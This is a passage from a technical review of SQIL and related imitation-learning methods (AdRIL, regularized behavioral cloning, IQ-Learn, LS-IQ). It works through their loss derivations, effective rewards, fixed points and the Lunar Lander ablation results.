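The size of the resulting error depends on the step size. Suppose a table entry moves one tenth of the way toward its target at each update, the target's future value is fixed, and labels of 0 and 1 are equally likely. The Q-value fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.115. An error of that size changes the odds between two actions by a factor of 1.12 at temperature 1 and 3.1 at temperature 0.1. Lowering the temperature brings the fixed point closer to the expert but makes the policy more sensitive to noise. A step size of 0.01 reduces the standard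 deviation to about 0.035, and steps that shrink over time can average out the noise.

A unique fixed point also does not guarantee that the algorithm reaches it. Whether it does depends partly on how quickly the agent's data change, which the idealized calculation leaves out.

### AdRIL and the claim of a fixed discriminator

Swamy and colleagues object instead that SQIL is a degenerate case of their own algorithm, AdRIL (adversarial reward-moment imitation learning), because SQIL never updates its discriminator. In their view, this removes the guarantees on solution quality and makes early stopping necessary. They also say that SQIL can be understood as solving the same matching game as GAIL or a related one.

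AdRIL works in rounds. In each round it computes a reward from all the data so far, trains the policy on that reward with entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, and adds the new policy's trajectories to the dataset. In round k the reward is

r_k(s,a) = (1/N_E) Σ_expert K((s_i,a_i), (s,a)) − (1/N_k) Σ_agent K((s_j,a_j), (s,a)).

The first sum covers every step of the N_E demonstrations, and the second covers every step of the N_k agent trajectories collected so far. The kernel K measures how similar two state-action pairs are. In discrete problems, it can be 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise. In continuous problems, it can be a Gaussian kernel, which decreases smoothly with distance. The reward is positive near expert data and negative near the agent's earlier data. With the discrete kernel and episodes of H steps, the reward simplifies to H(d_E − d̄), where d̄ is the average of d_π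 over the agent's past policies.

To compare AdRIL with SQIL, Swamy and colleagues use the discrete kernel and assume that no state occurs twice. The reward is then 1 at each expert data point, a negative amount proportional to 1/k on earlier agent trajectories, and 0 elsewhere. Before the agent has collected any data, the only rewards are 1 and 0, which SQIL uses throughout training. Under this assumption, it is therefore fair to describe SQIL as AdRIL without updates.

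The description no longer fits if states recur. SQIL's individual labels never change, but the effective reward at a state-action pair falls as the agent visits it more often, just as the output of GAIL's discriminator would. Most continuous tasks lie in between. Exact repeats are rare, so any averaging of the labels depends on the Q-network giving similar values to similar states. A network that memorized each transition separately could keep the demonstrations at a reward of 1 however well the agent copied them. AdRIL's kernel specifies how far each data point influences its neighbors, while in SQIL this depends on the network and how it is trained.

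Even with exact repeats, the two rewards differ near the expert. When the agent's data match the expert's, AdRIL's reward is 0 everywhere. SQIL's reward at λ_samp = 1 is 0.5 on the expert's pairs and 0 elsewhere, so the expert's actions keep an advantage over actions the expert never takes. In the one-state example with H = 1, AdRIL gives the following fixed points.

| Temperature τ | Expert's probability of action 1 | SQIL | AdRIL |
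|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.647 | 0.663 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.567 | 0.599 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.729 | 0.746 |

AdRIL is slightly closer to the expert in three of the four cases. SQIL is much closer when the expert always takes the same action and the temperature is low, because its advantage of about 0.5 is five times the temperature. But the comparison depends on the scale of AdRIL's reward, and multiplying that reward by a constant would have the same effect as lowering the temperature.

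In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, AdRIL avoided the collapse in performance they saw with SQIL, but they had to tune carefully how often it updated the reward. They tried six update intervals from 1,250 to 50,000 and chose the shortest, which gave the most stable updates. They also varied the sampling method by task, using SQIL's even split for a four-legged "ant" and ordinary sampling from the buffer for the half-cheetah. They recommend ordinary sampling by default because the even split made updates somewhat more stable in some environments but significantly hampered learning in others.

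### Old data in the buffer

SQIL's buffer, like AdRIL's dataset, contains data from earlier policies as well as the current one. The effective reward is therefore d_E/(d_E + λ_samp d̄), where d̄ averages over the agent transitions in the buffer. If the policy stops changing and old data leave the buffer, d̄ becomes d_π and the fixed point is the same as before. Until then, old data affect the size of the reward and the stability of learning.

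The agent's early data delay the decay of the effective reward. Suppose the agent collects some data that do not overlap with the expert's at all, then begins to imitate perfectly. At λ_samp = 1, the effective reward on the expert's pairs starts at 1. It falls to 0.667 once the agent has collected an equal amount of expert-like data, and to 0.526 after nine times the original amount. The reward therefore keeps falling long after the agent's behavior has become as good as it can be. At a fixed temperature, a lower reward makes the entropy bonus relatively more important, so the soft-optimal policy becomes more random. With a small buffer, which soon discards the early data, the reward reaches 0.5 sooner.

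Old data also make learning more stable. Suppose the agent imitates the expert that takes action 1 80 percent of the time, the temperature is 0.1, the buffer holds data only from the latest policy, and Q converges fully before the agent collects a new batch. If the first policy chooses both actions equally often, the effective rewards are 0.615 for action 1 and 0.286 for action 2, and the next policy takes action 1 with probability 0.964. Action 2 is now rare in the agent's data, so its effective reward rises to 0.849, and the following policy takes action 1 only 2 percent of the time. The policy ends up alternating between taking action 1 almost always and almost never. The only fixed point is a policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.729, but this version of the algorithm never reaches it.

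If the buffer instead keeps the data from every policy in equal amounts, the third policy takes action 1 with probability 0.720 and the fourth with probability 0.730, close to the fixed point. Replacing half the buffer with data from each new policy also works in this case. Real implementations of SQIL are less prone to such swings because they update Q in small steps and add new transitions gradually, but a small buffer combined with a low temperature makes them more likely.

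Zahavy and colleagues analyze a reward that depends on the average of all past occupancy measures. If the reinforcement learning algorithm and the changes in reward meet certain conditions, the average of the policies' occupancy measures converges to the optimum, with an error of order 1/√K after K rounds, though the individual policies may not converge. For a greedy agent, any fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that never randomizes, so they conclude that in general no fixed reward can single out the solution.

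A greedy version of SQIL behaves this way with the 80 percent expert. When the buffer contains too little of one action, that action has the higher effective reward, and the agent chooses it until the balance shifts. If the buffer keeps all its data, about 80 percent of the agent's choices over all of training will be action 1, but the policy at any given moment always takes a single action. SQIL returns only its final policy, and the guarantee for the average does not apply to that policy. Swamy and colleagues therefore use entropy regularization in AdRIL, which yields a single policy that randomizes but biases it toward randomness at higher temperatures.

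## Deriving SQIL from regularized behavioral cloning

Reddy and colleagues derived SQIL's constant rewards from behavioral cloning. They added a penalty to the cloning loss and rearranged the result into a soft Q-learning loss with a fixed reward. The penalty comes from Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), who trained a Q-function on demonstrations while keeping its implied rewards small in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*.

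### Classification with a penalty on implied rewards

Piot and colleagues treat imitation as classification, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. A score function q(s,a) rates each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. For a demonstrated state s with expert action a_E, the loss is

max_a [q(s,a) + l(s,a)] − q(s,a_E),

where the margin l is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. The loss is zero only if the expert's action beats all others by at least 1. If the expert's action scores 2 and the alternative 1.5, the loss is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The cloning loss V(s) − Q(s,a) for the same scores is 0.474. The two losses do much the same job, one with a hard maximum and a margin, the other with a softmax.

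Neither loss contains the next state, so both ignore the dynamics. In a separate paper on reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) argue that this is why classifiers generalize poorly outside the expert's data. Cloning also does not determine the overall level of Q in each state. *ShiQ* (2025), which applies Bellman equations to language models, uses the same freedom when it rewrites its equation without changing the optimal policy.

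A shift in that level does change the reward that Q implies. The Bellman equation normally takes a reward and gives a Q-function, but it also works in reverse. In soft form, the implied reward is

R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')].

Every Q-function has exactly one implied reward, and the softmax of Q is the optimal policy for it. (Piot and colleagues use the hard maximum in place of V.) If γ = 0.99 and all Q-values in one state rise by 50, the implied reward for acting in that state rises by 50, and the implied reward for any transition into it from elsewhere falls by 49.5. A penalty on implied rewards therefore discourages such arbitrary levels of Q by comparing each state with the states that follow it.

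The penalty in the 2014 method is λ times the average of |q(s,a) − γ max q(s',a')| over a set of recorded transitions. Piot and colleagues justify it by assuming that the true reward is sparse (zero almost everywhere). They don't need the environment's transition probabilities, because each recorded transition includes a sample of the next state. In random environments, the sampled penalty is at least as large as the true one. For example, ignoring discounting, if an action with score 1 leads to states worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, its implied reward is 0, but every sampled transition contributes a penalty of 1. Given enough data, a small sampled penalty still guarantees a small implied reward, but the method also penalizes actions with uncertain outcomes.

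The penalty can also be applied to transitions that don't come from the expert. Piot and colleagues tested their method on a simulated highway and on 100 randomly generated decision problems. With expert transitions alone, the penalty improved on plain classification, though only slightly in the random problems. Adding 100 trajectories of ten random actions each made the improvement large in both tests. Those trajectories show where actions lead in states the expert never visited, and plain classification cannot use that information.

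### The regularized cloning loss

Reddy and colleagues combine the penalty with the softmax cloning loss and change it in two ways. They present one change as replacing a penalty over all states with one over sampled states. Piot and colleagues had in fact already used samples, but from a fixed dataset, whereas Reddy and colleagues keep adding transitions from the current policy, so the penalty covers states the agent actually reaches. The other change is to square the implied reward instead of taking its absolute value. The result is the loss for regularized behavioral cloning (RBC):

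ℓ_RBC = ℓ_BC + λ Σ (Q(s,a) − γV(s'))²,

where the sum runs over both the demonstrations and the agent's transitions. The squared term is the soft Bellman error for a reward of zero.

The squared penalty favors a reward spread evenly over the demonstration, as SQIL's constant reward is, while the absolute penalty can allow a few large rewards. For example, ten rewards of 1 and a single reward of 10 have the same absolute total, but their squares sum to 10 and 100, respectively.

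### From the penalty to a constant reward

The derivation starts with a single demonstrated transition (s, a, s'). Let x = Q(s,a) − γV(s').

1. The cloning loss is V(s) − Q(s,a). Adding and subtracting γV(s') turns it into −x + [V(s) − γV(s')].
2. With the penalty, the total is λx² − x + [V(s) − γV(s')].
3. Completing the square gives λx² − x = λ(x − 1/(2λ))² − 1/(4λ).
4. Since x − 1/(2λ) = Q(s,a) − 1/(2λ) − γV(s'), the square is a soft Bellman error with reward 1/(2λ). The number 1/(4λ) is a constant and does not affect training.
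5. The bracket is left over. Over a demonstration s₀, s₁, ..., s_T with γ = 1, the brackets add up to V(s₀) − V(s₁) + V(s₁) − ... − V(s_T). Everything cancels except V(s₀) − V(s_T), and V(s_T) is zero if the episode is over.

The agent's transitions have no cloning term, so their squared errors keep a reward of zero. Altogether,

ℓ_RBC = λ Σ_demo (Q(s,a) − 1/(2λ) − V(s'))² + λ Σ_agent (Q(s,a) − V(s'))² + Σ V(s₀) + constant,

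where the last sum has one term per demonstration. SQIL drops the V(s₀) terms. With λ = 1/2, what remains is half the sum of squared Bellman errors with reward 1 on expert transitions and 0 on the agent's.

Step 3 depends on the squared term. With an absolute value instead, the corresponding expression is λ|x| − x. If λ is below 1, this decreases without bound as x grows, and if λ is above 1, its minimum is at x = 0, so neither case gives a finite positive reward.

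### Conditions on the derivation

The discount factor has to be 1 for the values of later states to cancel. Otherwise the leftover for one demonstration is

V(s₀) + (1−γ)[V(s₁) + ... + V(s_{T−1})].

For example, if V is 2, 1.5 and 1 in three successive states and the episode then ends, the leftover is 2 at γ = 1 and 2.25 at γ = 0.9. Each later state's value is multiplied by only 1−γ, but these contributions add up over long demonstrations. With γ = 0.99, 200 steps and similar values in every state, the later states contribute about twice as much as V(s₀). Setting γ to 1 removes their contribution, but with a reward or an entropy bonus at every step, the values are then finite only if episodes reliably end.

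Garg and colleagues prove a version of the cancellation that holds for any γ. If step t of each trajectory has weight γ^t, only the value of the starting state remains. Their IQ-Learn objective includes this value as a term. SQIL normally samples demonstrated transitions with equal weight, so the discounted cancellation does not apply to it.

The leftover also depends on how the demonstration ends. Reddy and colleagues assume that s_T is absorbing, with a fixed value of r_abs/(1−γ), where r_abs is the reward for each further step there. At γ = 1 this is finite only if r_abs is zero, which is the setting they use in all their experiments. If a recording stops at a time limit before the task ends, V(s_T) is learned like the value of any other state. The leftover is then V(s₀) − V(s_T), and dropping it removes two terms with opposite signs.

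SQIL omits a term from the regularized behavioral cloning loss. This term is a multiple of V(s₀) if all demonstrations start in the same state, and a sum of V over the starting states if they vary. The derivation still holds with varied starts, but the difference between the two losses then directly affects Q across the whole range of starting states.

The reward of 1 requires λ = 1/2. A weaker penalty of λ = 0.05 gives a reward of 10, equivalent to a reward of 1 at temperature 0.1. The cloning loss and the penalty must also use the same scaling, either both sums or both averages. If the cloning loss is a sum over 1,000 demonstrated transitions and the penalty is an average over them, λ = 1/2 gives a reward of 1,000. Using one λ for both datasets gives an agent transition the same weight as an expert transition, so λ_samp = 1. Reddy and colleagues obtain other values of λ_samp by weighting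 the two parts of the penalty separately in the derivation.

### Gradients through the next state's value

The most important condition is that the algorithm's updates use full gradients. The identity above relates two loss functions, so it carries over to their full gradients but not to semi-gradients. Reddy and colleagues write SQIL's update as a full gradient, but they recommend building SQIL on existing Q-learning code, which usually takes semi-gradients.

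With semi-gradients, the update directions for one expert transition are:

- SQIL: 2λ(Q(s,a) − γV(s'))∇Q(s,a) − ∇Q(s,a)
- RBC: 2λ(Q(s,a) − γV(s'))∇Q(s,a) − ∇Q(s,a) + ∇V(s)

The two gradients differ by ∇V(s) at every demonstrated step, whatever the value of γ. These terms don't cancel along the trajectory because a semi-gradient omits the gradient of −γV(s') from the preceding step, which is required for cancellation.

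In the cloning gradient, the term −∇Q(s,a) raises the Q-value of the expert's action, and ∇V(s) lowers the Q-values of all actions in proportion to their current probabilities. Semi-gradient SQIL keeps only the first term, so the alternatives become less attractive only indirectly, when the agent tries them and they lead to lower values. The agent's own data is therefore more important than it appears from the full-gradient derivation.

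The link also requires that the policy be the softmax of Q, which the soft actor-critic version only approximates.

### How far SQIL is regularized cloning

Reddy and colleagues subtitled one version of their paper *Imitation Learning via Regularized Behavioral Cloning*, and later work has described SQIL similarly. For instance, *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* describes it as behavioral cloning with the squared soft Bellman error as a regularizer. This is right about where the method came from, but it leaves out V(s₀), which is part of the loss SQIL minimizes even when every condition above holds.

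The V(s₀) term can be large. Suppose SQIL exactly fits a demonstration of T steps, with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 per step. Each Q-value on the path is then 1 plus the next state's value, and V is never lower than Q, so V(s₀) is at least T. Because RBC's loss includes V(s₀), the Q-function that is best for SQIL is generally not the best for RBC.

The contrast is sharpest with a hard maximum, as in versions of SQIL built on DQN. The same algebra then links SQIL to the regularized classifier of Piot and colleagues, with the margin set to zero and the penalty squared. Setting q to 0 everywhere minimizes that classifier's loss, because every action ties for the maximum and every implied reward is 0, but the policy has learned nothing. This solution does not minimize SQIL's loss, because its expert transitions have a target of 1. In this case, SQIL can learn only because it drops the starting value.

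*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) keeps the full cloning loss. The method fine-tunes language models on example texts with the usual likelihood loss plus λ times the squared implied reward. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so each action determines the next state and a single transition gives the implied reward exactly. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is computed only on the example texts, not on samples from the model. The paper reports small gains in task performance over likelihood training alone, clearest in mathematics and reasoning, and more varied outputs. These results support regularized cloning, but they are weak evidence about SQIL, which has a different loss and depends on the agent's data.

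### The Lunar Lander ablation

Reddy and colleagues tested the parts of the derivation in Lunar Lander. They collected 100 demonstrations from an expert trained with DQN, then trained each imitator from either the usual starting position or one that never occurs in the demonstrations. Besides full SQIL, they ran RBC and three reduced versions of SQIL. The first set λ_samp to 0 and so learned from demonstrations alone, the second set γ to 0, and the third collected its additional data with a uniformly random policy instead of the agent's own. They reported each method's best success rate over 100 consecutive training episodes, with standard errors over five random seeds.

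| Method | Shifted start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.31 |
| SQIL | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| RBC | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
| SQIL, random-policy samples | 0.47 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| SQIL, γ = 0 | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.02 |
| SQIL, no agent samples | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.87 ± 0.02 |
| Behavioral cloning | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.03 |

From the usual start, every method does well and cloning has the highest score, so the test separates them only when the agent must find its way from unfamiliar states. (GAIL's score from the shifted start was 0.67 or 0.98, depending on how it treated the ends of episodes.)

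Without the agent's samples, SQIL is hardly better than cloning. This agrees with the algebra, since the Bellman errors on demonstrations don't directly constrain Q anywhere else. Garg and colleagues saw the same pattern with IQ-Learn when they moved the lander's starting position to the top-left corner. Trained on demonstrations alone, the lander typically flew out of the frame. When it could practice in the environment, it learned to move back to the center and land, with an average reward of 250 from 10 demonstrations. They also found that penalizing implied rewards on the agent's states as well as the expert's, as RBC does, helped in this task.

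Setting γ to 0 removes the next state from the loss but keeps the agent's data. The agent's term then becomes a penalty on Q², which pulls Q toward zero in unfamiliar states and the policy toward random choice. This version still succeeds 41 percent of the time, so part of SQIL's advantage over cloning comes from having sensible default values where there are no demonstrations. Restoring the next state, which carries information about the dynamics, raises the success rate to 89 percent.

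Training with random-policy samples reaches only 0.47, even though the samples contain information about the dynamics. Piot and colleagues found that random trajectories were enough for a large improvement, but each of their highway trajectories began in a state chosen uniformly at random. A lander that starts in one place and fires its engines at random probably crashes before it visits many of the states that lead back to the demonstrated ones.

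### Why SQIL outperformed RBC

Reddy and colleagues had expected RBC to perform about as well as SQIL, but they found a gap of 0.23. The gap is about eight times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely cause. They attribute it to the V(s₀) term in RBC, which they say lowers the Q-values and makes the policy more random. SQIL avoids this effect because it drops the term.

An example with a single decision shows how this could work. Either of two actions ends the episode, the data contain one expert transition with action 1 and one agent transition with action 2, and λ = 1/2. SQIL learns Q-values of 1 and 0 and takes action 1 with probability 0.731. RBC's objective also favors a low V(s₀), and lowering the Q-value of the more likely action reduces V the most. RBC learns Q-values of 0.337 and −0.337 and takes action 1 with probability 0.663.

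The effect extends to states without demonstrations. In the earlier example with states A and B, the expert always stays in A. With γ = 0.9, λ = 1/2, equal weight on the four possible transitions, and full gradients, SQIL stays in A with probability 0.84 and returns from B with probability 0.67, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for RBC. The value of A exceeds that of B by only 0.39 under RBC, compared with 0.76 under SQIL, so the incentive to return to A is weaker.

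These examples support the explanation, but the experiment does not rule out others. If RBC's policy were simply too random, it should also have done worse from the usual start, where it matched SQIL. It may have matched SQIL there because the cloning loss trains the policy directly in demonstrated states, while in unfamiliar states the agent relies on differences in value that the V(s₀) term has reduced. Reddy and colleagues did not report the two policies' randomness or Q-values, which would have tested this.

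The comparison may also involve more than V(s₀). If γ was below 1, RBC's loss included the values of later states too, and if the updates were semi-gradients, the two methods differed at every demonstrated step.

Tuning could also explain the 0.23 gap. Reddy and colleagues expect that RBC would match SQIL with a better temperature, but they did not test this or report the λ they used for RBC. In the single-decision example, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.269 raises RBC's probability of taking action 1 to SQIL's 0.731. The gap is therefore good evidence that SQIL works better with little tuning, but much weaker evidence that the V(s₀) term itself is harmful.

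## SQIL and the inverse soft-Q objectives of IQ-Learn and LS-IQ

The starting-value term that SQIL drops from regularized cloning also appears in IQ-Learn and, in rearranged form, in its successor LS-IQ. Both methods come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that explains an expert's behavior, and both learn one soft Q-function that determines the policy and the reward. Their objectives, like SQIL's, contain Bellman errors with constant rewards, but how far SQIL is a special case of them depends on which terms and which version of each method are compared.

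### IQ-Learn's objective

Inverse reinforcement learning sets up a contest between a reward r and a policy π:

max over r, min over π of E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

E_E and E_π are averages over d_E and d_π, H(π) is the policy's average entropy, and ψ is a penalty on extreme rewards. Training the reward widens the gap between the expert's and the agent's average rewards, while training the policy narrows that gap and favors randomness. GAIL trains a separate network for each. Garg and colleagues instead replace r with the implied reward R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]. The best policy for a given Q is then the softmax of Q, so their method only has to learn Q.

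The agent's terms also simplify. Under the softmax policy, the implied reward plus entropy at each step averages V(s) − γV(s'), so the discounted cancellation described earlier leaves only the starting value:

E_π[R_Q] + H(π) = (1−γ) E[V(s₀)].

With a squared penalty on the expert's implied rewards, IQ-Learn maximizes

J(Q) = E_E[R_Q] − (1−γ) E[V(s₀)] − λ E_E[R_Q²].

This formula contains no agent data, but V(s₀), the current policy's expected return from s₀, takes their place. *Dual RL* describes the effect as raising Q at the expert's state-action pairs and lowering it at the actions the current policy would choose.

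The same completion of the square as in the cloning derivation gives R − λR² = −λ(R − 1/(2λ))² + 1/(4λ). Maximizing J is therefore the same as minimizing

λ E_E[(Q(s,a) − 1/(2λ) − γE[V(s')])²] + (1−γ) E[V(s₀)].

The first term is a Bellman error with a constant expert reward, which is 1 when λ = 1/2. The usual scaling of the χ² divergence gives λ = 1/4 and a reward of 2. So IQ-Learn, like SQIL, fits a constant reward on the demonstrations. To discourage other behavior, IQ-Learn lowers V(s₀), while SQIL fits a reward of 0 on the agent's transitions.

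The difference affects the size of the rewards. For a fixed policy, the reward that maximizes the objective at each pair is

r = (1 − d_π/d_E)/(2λ).

At λ = 1/2, this is 0 where the agent and the expert visit equally often and −99 where the agent visits 100 times as often, and it has no lower bound. Suppose an episode consists of one choice between two actions and the expert always takes the first. IQ-Learn drives the first Q-value toward 0 and the second toward minus infinity. The policy converges to the expert's, even at temperature 1, but the Q-values do not converge. In their continuous-control experiments, Garg and colleagues also penalized implied rewards on the agent's data to stabilize learning.

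### The offline form and regularized cloning

The same cancellation holds for trajectories from any policy, including the expert's. Garg and colleagues use this to train without an environment, estimating (1−γ)E[V(s₀)] as the average of V(s) − γV(s') over the expert's data. Substituting this estimate removes γV(s') from the linear terms and leaves the loss

E_E[V(s) − Q(s,a)] + λ E_E[R_Q²].

The first term is the cloning loss at temperature 1. The whole expression is the RBC loss without agent samples, if both parts are averages over the same data. This follows from the algebra and is a stronger claim than that of Garg and colleagues, who say only that their offline form "shares similarities with regularized behavior cloning". They also identify the same offline form with the objective of conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method, with all rewards set to 0.

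If the demonstrated transitions have equal instead of discounted weights, the loss is still RBC, but it no longer equals J, because the values of later states do not cancel.

When the agent can act, Garg and colleagues estimate the starting value from a batch that is half expert and half agent data, because they found that training on starting states alone overfits V(s₀). They note that the simplification to the cloning form does not apply here. However, if the expert and agent start from the same distribution, the mixed-batch estimate has the same expected value as the estimate from starting states alone. Online IQ-Learn with an equal penalty on both datasets then has the same expected loss as RBC with agent samples. If the agent starts elsewhere, as in the shifted Lunar Lander test, the mixed-batch estimate also lowers the values of the agent's own starting states, which RBC does not do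 directly.

### LS-IQ and the +1/−1 targets

LS-IQ starts from the version of IQ-Learn that people actually run, with the penalty on both datasets. Al-Hafez and colleagues write the penalty as

ψ = cα E_E[R_Q²] + c(1−α) E_π[R_Q²],

where c is its overall strength and α the share that falls on expert data, usually one half. They also keep the agent's return as a separate term and do not convert it to V(s₀). The objective is then

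E_E[R_Q] − E_π[R_Q] − βH(π) − cα E_E[R_Q²] − c(1−α) E_π[R_Q²],

where β is the weight on entropy. Each dataset now has one linear and one squared term, so the square can be completed twice.

1. On expert data, R − cαR² is largest at R = 1/(2αc).
2. On agent data, −R − c(1−α)R² is largest at R = −1/(2(1−α)c).

Apart from constants and an overall factor of c, maximizing the objective means minimizing

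α δ²(d_E, 1/(2αc)) + (1−α) δ²(d_π, −1/(2(1−α)c)) + (β/c) H(π).

With c = 1, the targets are +1 and −1 for α = 1/2, and +2 and −0.667 for α = 1/4.

SQIL's critic loss follows from deleting two terms. The first is the entropy term, which Al-Hafez and colleagues note doesn't affect the critic update because the policy is fixed during that update. The second is the agent's return, −E_π[R_Q]. Without it, the agent's data contribute only a squared penalty with target 0, while the expert's target stays at 1. At α = 1/2 and c = 1, the remaining loss is half of δ²(d_E, 1) + δ²(d_π, 0), which is SQIL with λ_samp = 1. When β = 1, the deleted return and entropy add up to (1−γ)E[V(s₀)], the same term that separates SQIL from RBC.

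Al-Hafez and colleagues call SQIL's rewards of 1 for the expert and 0 for the agent "infeasible in our setting" for α below 1. LS-IQ's expert and agent targets, weighted by α and 1−α respectively, always add up to 1/(2c) − 1/(2c) = 0, so if the expert's target is positive, the agent's must be negative. Changing c rescales both targets and changing α makes one larger relative to the other, but no finite setting gives 1 and 0. This restriction comes from LS-IQ's objective, and SQIL's own loss still has a minimum. Subtracting 1/2 from both of SQIL's rewards gives 1/2 and −1/2, which LS-IQ allows at α = 1/2 and c = 2.

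### The rewards at the optimum

When the expert and the agent visit the same state-action pair, each method averages its conflicting targets. With D = d_E/(d_E + d_π), the effective reward is D for SQIL and D × 1 + (1−D) × (−1) = 2D − 1 for LS-IQ. For IQ-Learn with the penalty on expert data alone, it is 2 − 1/D at λ = 1/2.

| Agent's visits relative to expert's | SQIL | LS-IQ | IQ-Learn, expert penalty only |
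|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half as many | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as many | 0.333 | −0.333 | −1 |
| 100 times as many | 0.010 | −0.980 | −99 |
| Agent only | 0 | −1 | No lower bound |

If episodes never end, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every Q-value by 1/(1−γ) and leaves the softmax policy unchanged. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature, so LS-IQ at temperature 1 gives the same policy as SQIL at temperature 0.5. With γ = 0.99, LS-IQ's Q-values equal 2Q − 100, where Q is SQIL's value. When episodes do end, the shift changes the value of ending early, and LS-IQ has a separate correction for such cases.

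The match also holds for individual transitions. Doubling SQIL's labels and then subtracting 1 gives LS-IQ's labels, so after the same change to Q, every Bellman error is exactly twice as large. Neural networks can still train differently under the two labelings because their outputs usually start near 0. For a perfect imitator with γ = 0.99, ignoring entropy, LS-IQ's final values on the expert's path are also near 0, while SQIL's are near 50.

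These formulas also show that whether the V(s₀) term hurts depends on how closely the agent's data match its current policy. Reddy and colleagues suggested that the term makes RBC's policy too random. The earlier single-decision example was consistent with this, but the agent's data there contained only the wrong action. If the data instead come from the agent's current policy, with λ = 1/2 and full gradients, setting the derivative of the RBC loss to zero gives an implied reward of (d_E − d_π)/(d_E + d_π), or 2D − 1. Dropping V(s₀) changes this reward to D, which halves the differences between actions and makes the policy more random. RBC's weaker result in Lunar Lander is therefore harder to explain than it first appeared.

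### The χ² divergence and the extra critic

Al-Hafez and colleagues show that choosing the best reward turns the gap between expert and agent into a χ² divergence. For α = 1/2 and c = 1 it is

½ Σ (d_E − d_π)²/(d_E + d_π),

the χ² divergence from the expert to an equal mixture of expert and agent. It is 0 when the two match and never more than 1. IQ-Learn's original penalty gives a χ² divergence with d_E alone in the denominator, which grows without limit if the agent visits pairs that the expert rarely does. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) uses LS-IQ's mixture penalty to fine-tune language models and derives the same kind of divergence, between the target policy and a mixture that includes the model's current policy.

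A policy trained on the reward 2D − 1 does not actually minimize this divergence. The policy affects the objective through its return, but also through the penalty on its own data, and the ordinary policy update ignores the second effect. The correct reward for the policy is minus the derivative of the divergence:

1. Let r = 2D − 1. The derivative of ½(d_E − d_π)²/(d_E + d_π) with respect to d_π is −r − ½r².
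2. The policy's reward should therefore be r + ½r².
3. Substituting r = 2D − 1 gives 2D − 1 + ½(4D² − 4D + 1) = 2D² − ½.

So the exact update uses D² where LS-IQ's simpler version uses D. A numerical example supports this. If the expert visits a pair with frequency 0.2 and the agent with frequency 0.1, D is 2/3. Raising the agent's frequency to 0.101 lowers this pair's contribution to the divergence by 0.000386, or 0.386 per unit of frequency. The formula with D² gives 0.389 for a very small change, while 2D − 1 gives 0.333.

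LS-IQ can supply the missing term with an extra network, the regularization critic, which estimates the agent's future discounted r². The algorithm adds this estimate to Q with weight c(1−α), which is 1/2 here. The original IQ-Learn objective doesn't need this correction, because its penalty applies only to expert data and does not depend on the policy.

Without the extra critic, idealized LS-IQ minimizes 2KL(d_E ‖ (d_E + d_π)/2) minus the entropy bonus. Idealized SQIL minimizes the same KL divergence, but without the factor of 2. The fixed points in the earlier one-state, two-action world show how much the choice of objective matters at temperature 1.

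| Method | Probability of action 1, expert always takes it | Probability of action 1, expert takes it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 0.647 | 0.567 |
| LS-IQ without the extra critic | 0.757 | 0.612 |
| LS-IQ with the exact χ² update | 0.672 | 0.604 |
| IQ-Learn, expert penalty only | 1 (as a limit) | 0.680 |

The exact update is further from the expert than the simpler one in both columns, but this does not make it wrong, because it minimizes a different trade-off between divergence and entropy. All of these numbers also depend on the scale of the reward. Al-Hafez and colleagues compared versions of LS-IQ with and without the extra critic on simulated robots, using ten random seeds. They found that their additional critics had little effect, and left the regularization critic out of their main experiments.

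### Fixed and adaptive targets

A more important difference from SQIL is that the version of LS-IQ in those main experiments uses a fixed target, Q_max = r_max/(1−γ), for every expert transition, in place of r_max + γV(s'). Q_max is the Q-value the expert would have if it earned r_max at every step forever, which is 100 for r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99. This version also clips the targets for the agent's transitions to the range of possible Q-values.

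The fixed target removes most of the decay in the expert's reward. Suppose the expert stays in one state forever and the agent copies it perfectly. With ordinary targets of +1 and −1, the two rewards cancel and Q settles at 0, leaving out entropy. With the fixed target, Q satisfies

Q = ½ × 100 + ½(−1 + 0.99Q),

which gives Q = 98.0 and an implied reward of 0.98. Even if the agent's data have twice the weight of the expert's, the implied reward is still 0.96. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed target biases the method toward expert data and that they justify it only intuitively, but they report a large improvement from it. It means that results for LS-IQ say little about SQIL's loss, despite the close algebraic link between the two.

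*RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) groups SQIL and LS-IQ as methods that pull implied rewards toward fixed targets, and objects that such targets treat all tasks and state-action pairs alike. That is true of the labels, but the effective reward still varies across pairs depending on how often the agent visits them. *RIZE* replaces the R_Q² penalty with (R_Q − λ_E)² on expert data and (R_Q − λ_π)² on agent data, where λ_E and λ_π are learned numbers that track the average implied reward on each dataset.

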